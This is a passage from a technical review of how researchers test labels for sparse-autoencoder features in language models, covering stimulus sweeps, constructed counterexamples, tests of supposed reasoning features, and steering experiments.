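T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes a similar search in public models. The search used 1,000 web documents with 150-character lines to find features whose average activation varied strongly with position in the line. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was most active about 62 characters into a line, and one in Gemma 2 9B at about 69. The peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features in each model covered almost the whole line. The activation curves were less clean in GPT-2, which predicted fewer than 20% of the line breaks correctly.

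T-Tech also compared the tuning curves with Neuronpedia's labels for the same features. The labels often sounded plausible but missed the connection with position. T-Tech doesn't report how many labels were wrong, so the comparison is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Because T-Tech used only one line width, a feature that peaks at 62 characters could be responding to the characters so far or to the 88 that remain.

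### Stepping through a number

A number written in a sentence is even easier to vary. In Anthropic's 2026 work on emotion concepts, researchers varied a stated drug dose. Raising the dose adds no emotional words to the text, so emotional vocabulary can't explain any change in activation. But the size of the number could, so the test also needs a second set of texts in which a larger number is harmless.

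Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, gave 17 language models the sentence "The number is n", with n from 1 to 40, and measured how individual neurons responded. Every model had neurons that closely tracked n, but the shape of their tuning curves depended on how the researchers chose the neurons.

Ranking neurons by the correlation between their activation and n favors those whose activation rises or falls steadily as n increases. Suppose a neuron's activation instead peaks midway between 20 and 21 and falls off equally on both sides. The correlation is exactly zero because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, so the neuron would rank near the bottom even though it responds strongly to the number.

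Wu and colleagues also fitted a quadratic function of n, which allows for curved responses, and found bell-shaped neurons in every model. The correlation ranking had found none. Their share of each model's 30 best-tuned neurons ranged from zero in several Qwen models to 43% in Llama 3.1 70B. Even a quadratic is too broad to fit a neuron that is active only from 10 to 13. The studies of line position avoided this problem by selecting features whose average activation varied a lot, whatever the shape of the curve.

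Top-activating examples would show only part of both shapes. For a neuron whose activation rises steadily with the size of the number, the list would contain the largest numbers in the corpus. "Large numbers" would be a natural label, but it would miss that the neuron also distinguishes 5 from 10. For a neuron with a bell-shaped response that peaks at 17, the list might contain only 17. The reader couldn't tell whether the neuron also responds to 14 and 20, or whether it responds to the quantity or only to the digits.

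Wu and colleagues addressed that last question by repeating the sweep with the numbers spelled out, so that "17" became "seventeen". Like changing the alphabet of a Serbian sentence, this changes the form but keeps the meaning. If a neuron responds to the quantity, its two tuning curves should match. For bell-shaped neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation between the curves was 0.59 to 0.70. For randomly chosen neurons it was 0.30 to 0.51, so only part of the match is evidence of a response to quantity. In Qwen3-14B the correlation was 0.01, which means that the curve for digits did not predict the curve for words.

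A sweep also needs suitable steps. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, inserted 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five fixed sentences, such as one calling the number a quantity. Instead of studying single neurons or features, this work compared the full list of activations at a layer. For every pair of numbers, it measured how far apart the two lists were and tested two rules for predicting the distance:

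distance = a + b |n₁ − n₂|

distance = a + b |log n₁ − log n₂|

Under the linear rule, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 510 and 520, while under the logarithmic rule they are as far apart as 500 and 1,000. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the logarithmic rule explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14–32% for the linear rule. The logarithmic rule also fitted better in every layer tested in the second half of both main models, and for durations and distances as well as plain numbers.

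Larger numbers have more digits, so digit count is a confound. Cacioli found that the logarithm of the number explained 55–63% of the variation and the digit count 8–15%, so digits matter but are not the main cause. Tokenization doesn't explain the result either. Llama 3 treats 25 of the 26 numbers as single tokens and Mistral 7B splits all of them, yet both had logarithmic spacing.

One possible explanation is that small numbers are much more common in text. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly in proportion to n^(−0.77). Wu and colleagues show what the best spacing would be for an idealized model that places all numbers on a line and can distinguish only a limited number of positions. If φ(n) is the position of n and p(n) its frequency, each stretch of the line should be proportional to how often the numbers in it occur:

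φ′(n) ∝ p(n)

If p(n) is proportional to 1/n, this makes φ(n) proportional to log n. The argument covers only positions on the line, so the tuning curve of any one neuron may still be bell-shaped.

Logarithmic spacing would also fit the widening curves of the character-count features, and it affects how a researcher should design a sweep. On a logarithmic scale, the numbers from 1 to 100 take up two-thirds of the range from 1 to 1,000. A sweep of that range in steps of 25, starting at 1, would test only four numbers up to 100 (1, 26, 51 and 76) and 36 above it. It could miss a feature that is active only from 5 to 15.

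## Constructed texts that try to refute a label

Labels such as "days of the week" or "reasoning" name properties without a scale, so a researcher can't test them with a sweep. But a feature labeled "days of the week" should still be active on a sentence about Thursday and inactive on one about the Declaration of Independence. Researchers can therefore look for texts on which a label is likely to fail, as Karne did by translating labeled topics into Serbian, and count the misses and false alarms.

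### GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels from OpenAI's original automatic-labeling project. They chose these at random from the highest-scoring labels, those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all the texts the label describes and on no others.

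To look for misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To look for false alarms, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those phrases fit the label. They then checked the sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

On average, a neuron was inactive on 36% of the sentences that fit its label, and half of the phrases that activated it didn't fit the label. The table lists some of the errors.

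| Label | A miss | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| days of the week | Thursday as a day for groceries | a sentence about the Declaration of Independence |
| four-digit years | a re-entry in 2003 | a sentence about revamping a website |
| color-related words | a garden in shades of magenta | a sentence about opening a bakery |
| reflexive pronouns | "She prepared herself" | a sentence about twisting a doorknob |

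The labels did much better than randomly assigned ones, with an average F1 score of 0.56 against 0. F1 combines the two error rates and is 1 for a perfect label. The test was strict about false alarms because it counted any activation above zero, however weak. GPT-4 had written the labels from strong activations, and a test limited to those would probably have found fewer false alarms, but the low threshold does less to explain the misses.

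A label can have this many misses and still get a high simulation score because the score used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half the texts it describes. The simulation score can reveal this only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share p of the corpus contains it, the chance is

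1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

That is about 0.5% when "2001" appears in one excerpt out of 1,000. Among the 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of only −0.1 with F1, so a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label. However, all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any relation hard to detect.

Writing test sentences also exposes how vague many labels are. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's collection contain the phrase "related to". The tester has to decide whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks, and the error rates depend on these decisions.

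### Whether the neuron carries the concept

A neuron can be active on years without the model using it to work with years. To test whether the model uses a neuron this way, Huang and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

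They did this for groups of neurons with similar labels, covering numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. In most tasks, replacing the neurons whose labels scored best for a concept changed the answer about as often as replacing the same number of random neurons. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. It worked much better to ignore the labels and choose neurons by measuring which were active on the relevant tokens and inactive on others. In the first layer, the best 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

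The layers therefore carried these concepts, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron whose replacement changed the answer in the expected way, which suggests that each concept is spread over hundreds of neurons. They acknowledge that a neuron labeled "numbers" might matter in some task they didn't try, but argue that each failed task is a further reason to doubt the label.

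### Misses caused by the feature

When a feature is inactive on a text that fits its label, the label may be wrong or the feature may be flawed. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has two clear cases of bad labels. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. Another feature was labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but texts full of such verbs did not activate it either. It responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and new texts written to fit that description activated it more strongly than any of the examples on Neuronpedia.

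In other cases, a better label would not help, because the feature is inactive on texts that seem to belong with its own examples. In the experiment described earlier, Tian and colleagues therefore had a language model write new texts from a feature's activating snippets rather than its label. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it. When they also added an automatic label to the prompt, the new texts activated the feature less often. After reading samples, they concluded that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

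Sensitivity was high on average but fell as dictionaries grew. For Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of sparse autoencoder. Absorption probably contributes, since a larger dictionary has more specific features that can activate in place of general ones. Sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with the usual label scores, so a high score is weak evidence that a feature has few misses.

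These averages cover only features that are common and stay active on short snippets. This restriction excluded 51% of features in the smaller Gemma dictionaries and 79% in the largest, so the averages may be too favorable, especially for large dictionaries. The new texts seem to be a fair test. They were slightly less likely than pairs of real examples to share a run of five or more tokens (3.1% against 3.7%), so the language model was not simply copying. The human judges also rated all 16 texts written for unrelated features as weakly related or unrelated.

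A label can still be too broad when sensitivity is high. Suppose a feature's snippets are all requests for help with making weapons, and someone labels it "harmful requests". The language model will write more requests about weapons, and the feature may be active on every one. The sensitivity is then 1, even if the feature is inactive on requests for help with fraud. To find those misses, the tester has to start from the label and choose harmful requests unlike the examples.

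### Near-miss sentences

The opposite approach is to choose texts that resemble the examples but leave the feature inactive, as FALCON does with photographs. Random inactive texts test a label much less well. For example, the label "the word *stop*" is too broad for EleutherAI's feature, which activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If one in 1,000 inactive texts contains "stop" in another context, a random set of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and a single error would barely lower the label's score.

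Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, made refutation part of automatic labeling. They search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, and use them to refute labels that are too broad. They then revise the label repeatedly using a tree-based search. They also divide each label into components, so that it can list the unrelated things a feature responds to instead of covering them all with one vague phrase. They report that the component format and tree-based search improve the labels, and that testing on similar sentences exposes biases in existing labeling methods.

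Near-miss sentences come only from the existing corpus, and because the feature is inactive on them, they can't reveal false alarms, where the feature activates on text that doesn't fit the label. To test a label as ambitious as "reasoning", researchers have had to write new examples of both near misses and false alarms.

### Finding candidate reasoning features

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Several research groups have looked for sparse-autoencoder features that represent this reasoning, usually by choosing features that are much more active on chains of thought than on other text. But chains of thought also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let's", so a feature for one of these words would pass the same test.

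Comparing good reasoning with bad has a similar problem. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes features that separate the two, but three structural properties account for most of the separation: text length, a closed reasoning block, and a boxed final answer. The features may mostly indicate whether a solution is finished.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, systematically try to refute the label "reasoning". They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three conditions. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, must not respond to other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and must stay active when the wording of the reasoning changes but its logic does not.

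They took reasoning text from two collections, one of 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of 6,000 general questions with written reasoning. Ordinary text came from the Pile. They used 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded a feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

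d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

The 100 features with the largest d became the candidates. The researchers repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, reasoning collection or ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, which used two Gemma 3 models and a reasoning model from DeepSeek, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so the candidates distinguished reasoning text from ordinary text.

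### Inserting words into ordinary text

Next, Ma and colleagues identified the tokens that activated each candidate feature most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight methods, such as adding three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or inserting short phrases. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token passage. For each method, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and computed d for the difference. They classified each feature by the method with the largest effect.

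The table combines the results for the 1,400 candidates in the 14 main configurations. Some features count more than once because they were candidates for both reasoning collections.

| Effect of the inserted tokens | d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

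Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each main configuration responded to the inserted tokens, and between 43% and 96% did across all 22 configurations. These figures include small effects. With 500 passages in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2, even with eight attempts. But at that size, if activations followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen altered passage would have a higher activation than a randomly chosen unaltered one only 56% of the time.

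The inserted tokens also had much less effect in the older Gemma 2 models, where at most 8% of the candidates showed a large effect and about half showed a negligible one. The finding therefore applies mainly to the newer Gemma models and, to a lesser degree, the two Llama-based ones.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

For the features that barely responded to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. They examined up to 20 features per configuration, in four steps:

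1. Gemini receives the feature's strongest tokens and several activating passages, and proposes what the feature detects.
2. It writes five texts that fit this proposal but involve no reasoning. A text counts as a false alarm if its activation is more than half the highest activation in the reasoning collection.
3. It rewrites five of the activating passages in different words while trying to preserve the reasoning. A rewritten passage counts as a miss if its activation is below 5% of that highest value.
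4. It repeats the process, up to ten times, until it has three false alarms and three misses. It then writes a final description and decides whether the feature is a genuine reasoning feature.

None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations passed, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 126 features from the other eight configurations passed either.

Gemini's final description of one rejected feature was of a writer planning aloud, with "I" or "me" near words such as "need" and "should". The feature was active on passages about dividing 17 candies between two children and sharing bananas among friends. These examples alone might suggest the label "arithmetic reasoning". But the feature was also active on instructions for assembling a bookshelf, checking the air in car tires and setting an alarm clock, all written in phrases such as "First, I need to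 determine". It was inactive on a version of the candy problem that kept the arithmetic ("17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind") but dropped the first person.

Another feature was active on passages that broke a problem into parts. The counterexamples showed that it responded to words like "separately" and "individually" in a series of steps, including those for curling hair and ironing shirts. In both cases, the failed predictions led to a more accurate label.

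### Why sparsity might favor cue words

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that offers a possible explanation. They represent a model's activations on a piece of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a cue, such as the word "wait", that appears with the same strength a in every piece of reasoning. The vector g contains everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random, is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary has a feature for each of the k directions, so without a sparsity penalty it could reproduce h exactly.

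The penalty charges λ for each unit of activation. If x is the strength of h along one direction, the activation z with the lowest total cost is

z = x − λ/2 if x > λ/2,  x + λ/2 if x < −λ/2,  and 0 otherwise

(In this simplified model, activations can be negative.) Each strength therefore shrinks by λ/2, and those smaller than λ/2 disappear. The cue has its whole strength in one direction, so it loses λ/2 only once. The varying part has a typical strength of only b/√(k − 1) in each direction, so with enough directions nearly all of it disappears. The theorem limits how much can remain:

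average of (z₂² + … + zₖ²) ≤ b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4. The cue then keeps an activation of 0.8. At most 5.4% of the varying part's squared size remains if it is spread over 100 directions, and at most 0.007% if it is spread over 400. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of using a penalty.

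The theorem's mathematics is sound, but its assumptions determine which part is lost. It shows that sparsity favors whatever is stable and concentrated in one direction, and Ma and colleagues assume that this is a word and that reasoning is only the varying part. If a model had one direction that was active whenever it abandoned a plan, whatever the wording, that direction could take the place of v₁ and sparsity would preserve it. Some features stay active when a sentence changes language, which suggests that meaning can sometimes be this stable. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't cover how training chooses the directions. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for the experiments, which provide the case against particular features.

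### Is a feature that responds to a cue only a cue feature?

Inserting cue words fills the cell of the earlier two-by-two design that has the cue but no reasoning. A feature that responds only to the cue will be active there, but so will one that responds separately to the cue and to reasoning and adds the two responses. Distinguishing them also requires texts with reasoning but no cue. Ma and colleagues created such texts by paraphrasing, but only for features that had barely responded to the inserted tokens. For the other 74% of the main candidates, the label "reasoning" produces false alarms, but the feature may also respond to reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that such mixed features may exist.

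Their activation figures for one configuration are consistent with this possibility. The candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 with inserted tokens and 558 on reasoning text, so the tokens accounted for nearly all of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the tokens accounted for only about a third of the difference in medians.

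The features that went through both tests had to meet a very strict standard, because three false alarms and three misses are enough to reject a feature, however many other texts it classifies correctly. The "starts with S" feature that is inactive on "short" would probably fail too, although its label is useful. The study doesn't run the same procedure on features with uncontroversial labels, such as "Hebrew text", which would show how many ordinary features pass. Without that comparison, the result of zero out of 248 is less informative than it looks.

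However, the counterexamples were clear and not hard to find. A false alarm needs at least ten times the maximum activation allowed for a miss. Gemini finished within two rounds for 75% of the 153 features counted. For each of those features, at least three of its first ten attempts at each kind of counterexample must have succeeded.

It's also debatable whether some of the texts are valid counterexamples. The thresholds apply to a text's activation, not to whether it contains reasoning. Working out which tire looks low is arguably a simple form of reasoning, in which case the feature is right to activate. Some of the paraphrases lose the reasoning along with the wording. In one original passage, the writer considers how to answer a question about current AI research, but the new version only reports that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a feature for deliberation should be inactive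 on it. The rewritten candy problem is a much better test because it keeps the arithmetic. Human judges, like those who compared texts for Tian and colleagues, could have separated the good counterexamples from the doubtful ones.

How strict the definition should be depends on what the label is for. A feature used to detect reasoning in a model's output has to work even when the model stops writing "I need to", and the paraphrases show that many candidates would fail. The same features could still be used to find passages of step-by-step planning in ordinary chain-of-thought text. The experiments justify rejecting "reasoning" as a label for most of these features. They don't show, and Ma and colleagues don't claim, that a sparse autoencoder can't represent reasoning, perhaps across many features at once.

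### The case for reasoning features

Researchers who have reported reasoning features don't appear to have replied directly to Ma and colleagues, but their own work contains some counterarguments. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues started from the vocabulary that reasoning models consistently use and looked for features tied to it. Because this method selects features for their response to words like "wait" or "but", that response alone can't refute the label. Researchers still need other evidence that a feature represents more than the words.

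Interventions might provide that evidence. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein extracted features from two small Pythia models as they worked on school mathematics problems. They copied a small set of features from runs with chain of thought into runs without it. This raised the log-probability of the answer in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. A feature for a word that merely accompanies reasoning would not obviously have this effect. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and then reconsider its answer, using abilities it already had. The feature would then change the model's behavior even though it represented only the word.

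Several of Galichin's collaborators have since become more doubtful about sparse autoencoders in general. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they built artificial data with known true features. Three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of those features, though they explained about 71% of the variance.

Whether a feature depends on a few words can also be measured without writing any counterexamples. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, calculate how much a small change to each earlier token would alter a feature's activation. If p(t) is token t's share of the total influence, the feature's nonlocality is

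H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Nonlocality is 0 if one token has all the influence and 4 if 16 tokens share it equally. Lin and colleagues compared pairs of candidate reasoning features, one that depended on context and one driven by particular tokens. The context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality in 73–84% of pairs. This supports the distinction that Ma and colleagues drew by inserting words. But high nonlocality doesn't guarantee an abstract meaning, since a feature for French text could draw on every word in a passage.

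In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge a general pessimism about reasoning features. They suspect the problem comes from training sparse autoencoders on one token at a time, which favors features for individual words. They instead averaged the model's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A single "wait" barely changes the average of a long passage, while a change of plan may affect many of its tokens.

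They tested whether the new features could detect backtracking, in which a writer abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. In their example of backtracking without the usual cue, a traveler finds the route blocked and suggests going back to try another. "Please wait by the entrance" contains the cue word "wait" but no backtracking. After they removed the cue words from reasoning texts, the new features still detected 66% of the backtracking, while two token-level sparse autoencoders detected less than 5%. In a random sample of 1,000 features from each dictionary, 34.8% of the new features had a consistent meaning beyond surface wording, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level dictionary.

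The 66% figure shows that sparsity doesn't by itself prevent an autoencoder from detecting a form of reasoning when the familiar words are gone. The autoencoder still missed about a third of the cases, and the figure doesn't measure false alarms. A feature for hesitant or informal writing might also stay active without the cue words. Testing the label "backtracking" would therefore require texts in the same style with no change of plan, and texts in a different style where the plan does change.

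## Labels tested by changing the model's activations

The tests so far change the input and measure how a feature responds. They don't measure how the feature affects the model's output, which can be quite different from what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and competition. A label that said so would be correct about when the feature is active, but strengthening the feature makes the model write about war. It seems to promote the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

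Researchers test for such effects by steering. If x is the list of activations at one layer and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, they replace x with

x′ = x + c dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖

and let the model continue from there. A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c suppresses it. To remove exactly as much of the feature as is present, they use

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation. Both formulas leave the rest of x alone. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn against replacing x with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction instead. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the output may change because of what it leaves out.

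### Labels written from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues labeled features by their effects, using two methods. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second strengthens the feature while the model processes 32 random text snippets, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then writes a label from either list.

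They compared these labels with the usual ones, written from top-activating examples, on two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the label and five that don't, and the label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, another language model is given three sets of texts, one generated with the feature strengthened and two with other features strengthened, and has to pick the set that matches the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

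For features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), labels from top-activating examples passed the output test 49% of the time, and labels from the two output methods passed 57% and 55%. Labels from top-activating examples did better on the input test. Labels that used both kinds of evidence beat the best single method on both tests by 6 to 10 points. None of the single methods did very well on the output test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe as fairly noisy.

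They also compared labels by hand for 100 features whose input and output labels had both passed. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% the output label was more general, and for another 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together, like business and war. For the remaining 13% the two labels had no clear connection.

Output-based labels can suggest inputs for features that have no known activating examples. The researchers used these labels and lists of tokens to write prompts that activated 62% of the supposedly dead residual-stream features they tried. But most of the successful prompts contained only one ordinary token, so they reveal little about how the features behave in real text. The method is also limited to what tokens can express. It would probably work poorly on the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since no particular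 word is associated with being 40 characters into a line.

### Features that detect and features that promote

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often a feature promotes the same tokens that activate it. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthened the feature. If the highest-ranked token from the list has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is the increase in

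(1 − r / V) p

Across 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, input and output scores were rarely both high. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern was reversed in the last third.

One early feature was strongly active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the researchers strengthened it a lot, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With moderate steering, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

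A label can be correct even if it fails a steering test. "The word *primary*" is a good description of what activates the "primary" feature, but steering with that feature made the model repeat "school", as one would expect if the model were treating "primary" as the word it had just read. A judge looking for "primary" in the output would wrongly reject the label. Another feature had high scores on both measures and was associated with "contact", but steering with it made the model write "lenses".

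Arad and colleagues report that choosing features with high output scores makes steering two to three times as effective on AxBench, a public benchmark, compared with previously published results. In their own runs, filtering features this way improved steering from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The output score is therefore useful, but it accounts for only part of the reported two- to threefold gain.

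### Scoring a label by its effect

Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of text. Its detection score was only 0.6, not far above chance. To give credit to labels for features like this, they introduced an intervention score. If z is the label, the score is the average of

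log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | unsteered text)

where p is the probability that a scoring language model gives to the label after reading the text. The score is positive if steering makes the label a more likely description.

Changing a feature's activation strongly enough can make a model repeat one word over and over, and that output is very easy to label. The researchers therefore adjusted the strength of the change, c, separately for each feature until the model's next-token probabilities had shifted by a fixed amount. At the same amount of shift, labels for real features scored higher than labels for random directions or labels shuffled between features.

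Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. The fuzzing scores were for labels written from inputs, and the intervention scores were for separate labels written from the effects of steering. The result therefore suggests that some features that are hard to label from their inputs are easier to label from their effects, not that a good input label is a bad output label.

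### A sweep of steering strength

Many steering tests use a single strength. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for instance, describes a routine check that adds five times a feature's direction to the model's activations on three prompts, then has a language model judge whether the text has moved toward the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that one strength isn't enough because the effect can change with strength. Their approach resembles a sweep of stimuli, except that it varies the model's activations in steps and keeps the input the same.

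In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, they studied a feature they had labeled "AI self-disclaimer" from its top-activating examples. They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it is sentient, and collected 12 answers to each at five steering strengths. For scale, the model's activations had an average length of about 1,577. The last column gives the share of answers that never repeated a run of five words and had a reasonably varied vocabulary.

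| Steering strength c | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers free of heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature reduced disclaimers, as expected from its label. Strengthening it should have kept them common, but at +500 the model mostly dropped them and wrote in a contemplative voice instead, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes only part of the feature's range.

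The paper acknowledges the main weakness of this result: only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition. Most of the others repeated the same phrases about pondering. The usual automatic check, which looks for very short answers and single words repeated in a row, flagged none of the 96.

A feature in Gemma 2 2B with a similar label gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and 89% of the answers were free of heavy repetition. But disclaimers fell only from 97% to 61%, so most answers had both the "we" voice and a disclaimer. The label predicted the fall in disclaimers but not the new voice.

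The original label for the Qwen feature may also have been a poor reading of the examples. When the researchers gave its four top-activating examples to two fresh copies of Claude Opus 4.7, both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. That label fits the contemplative voice quite well. The examples also came from the model's own answers to introspective questions rather than from a broad corpus. But steering produced the same voice in answers about recipes and car engines, which the top examples could not have shown.

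Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't know how common such changes are. An automatic screen of 50 Qwen features flagged one, but steering that feature produced repetitive junk.

### Was it the feature or the size of the push?

Any large change to a model's activations can disturb its output. Researchers steer with random directions of the same size to separate this damage from the effect of a particular feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this in a second experiment, where they suppressed the disclaimer feature together with features for philosophy of mind and wonder. The model then kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as a difficulty level of "Vc. 100+".

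An automatic detector found such codes in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 texts steered with 50 random directions. The random directions changed the length and direction of the activations by about as much, so the size of the change can't explain the codes. Suppressing five other sets of three features produced no codes in 360 texts. But the random directions did reduce the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

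This control doesn't cover the disclaimer sweep, so any push of that size might have caused some of the fall in disclaimers at +500. A random push is much less likely to have produced the contemplative voice, in which introspective words became about 25 times as frequent.

A push can also be too weak. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that didn't respond at any tested strength ranged from 2.7% at one layer to 46% at a later layer of the same model. A feature that seems to have no effect may only need a stronger push, but a stronger push is more likely to garble the text. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) therefore interprets an effect only if the model still gives well-formed answers.

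### Why activations can't replace steering

Steering would be unnecessary if a feature's activations on ordinary text were enough to predict its effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that in general they aren't. Let F(x) be some output of the model, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let Δ be a small change to the activations. The effect of the change is approximately the average of

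Δ · ∇F(x)

where the gradient ∇F(x) measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. Now take a direction v at right angles to every difference between the activations that the texts produce, and let x₁ be one of those activations. A second model with the output

G(x) = F(x) + v · (x − x₁)

gives exactly the same output as the first on every text, so no correlation or other score computed from the texts can tell the two apart. But the effect of the change differs between them by Δ · v. Unless Δ is a combination of differences the texts already contain, that number can be anything, and even the sign of the effect is undetermined.

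The same reasoning applies to controlled stimuli. They can produce a wider range of activations than a corpus, but they only show what the model does with activations that some input produces. Steering can move activations in a direction that no input does.

In practice, researchers have the model and can use its gradient to predict how removing a feature will change the output. Guo and colleagues tested this on four models by removing one feature at a time and checking whether the output rose or fell. When a removal had an effect, the gradient predicted the right direction 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for a linear fit to the feature's activations. The linear fit used only the last token, so it often predicted no change for features active earlier in the text. The researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

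### What steering can settle

Suppose top-activating examples suggest the label "apologies that contain the word *sorry*", but controlled stimuli show that the feature is also active on "I apologize". The controlled stimuli settle this disagreement because it is about inputs, and steering can't overturn the result. If strengthening the feature makes the model write "sorry", the reason may simply be that "sorry" is the most common way to apologize. Steering can show whether the feature makes the model apologize at all. Detecting apologies therefore requires evidence about which inputs activate the feature, while producing or preventing them requires evidence from steering.

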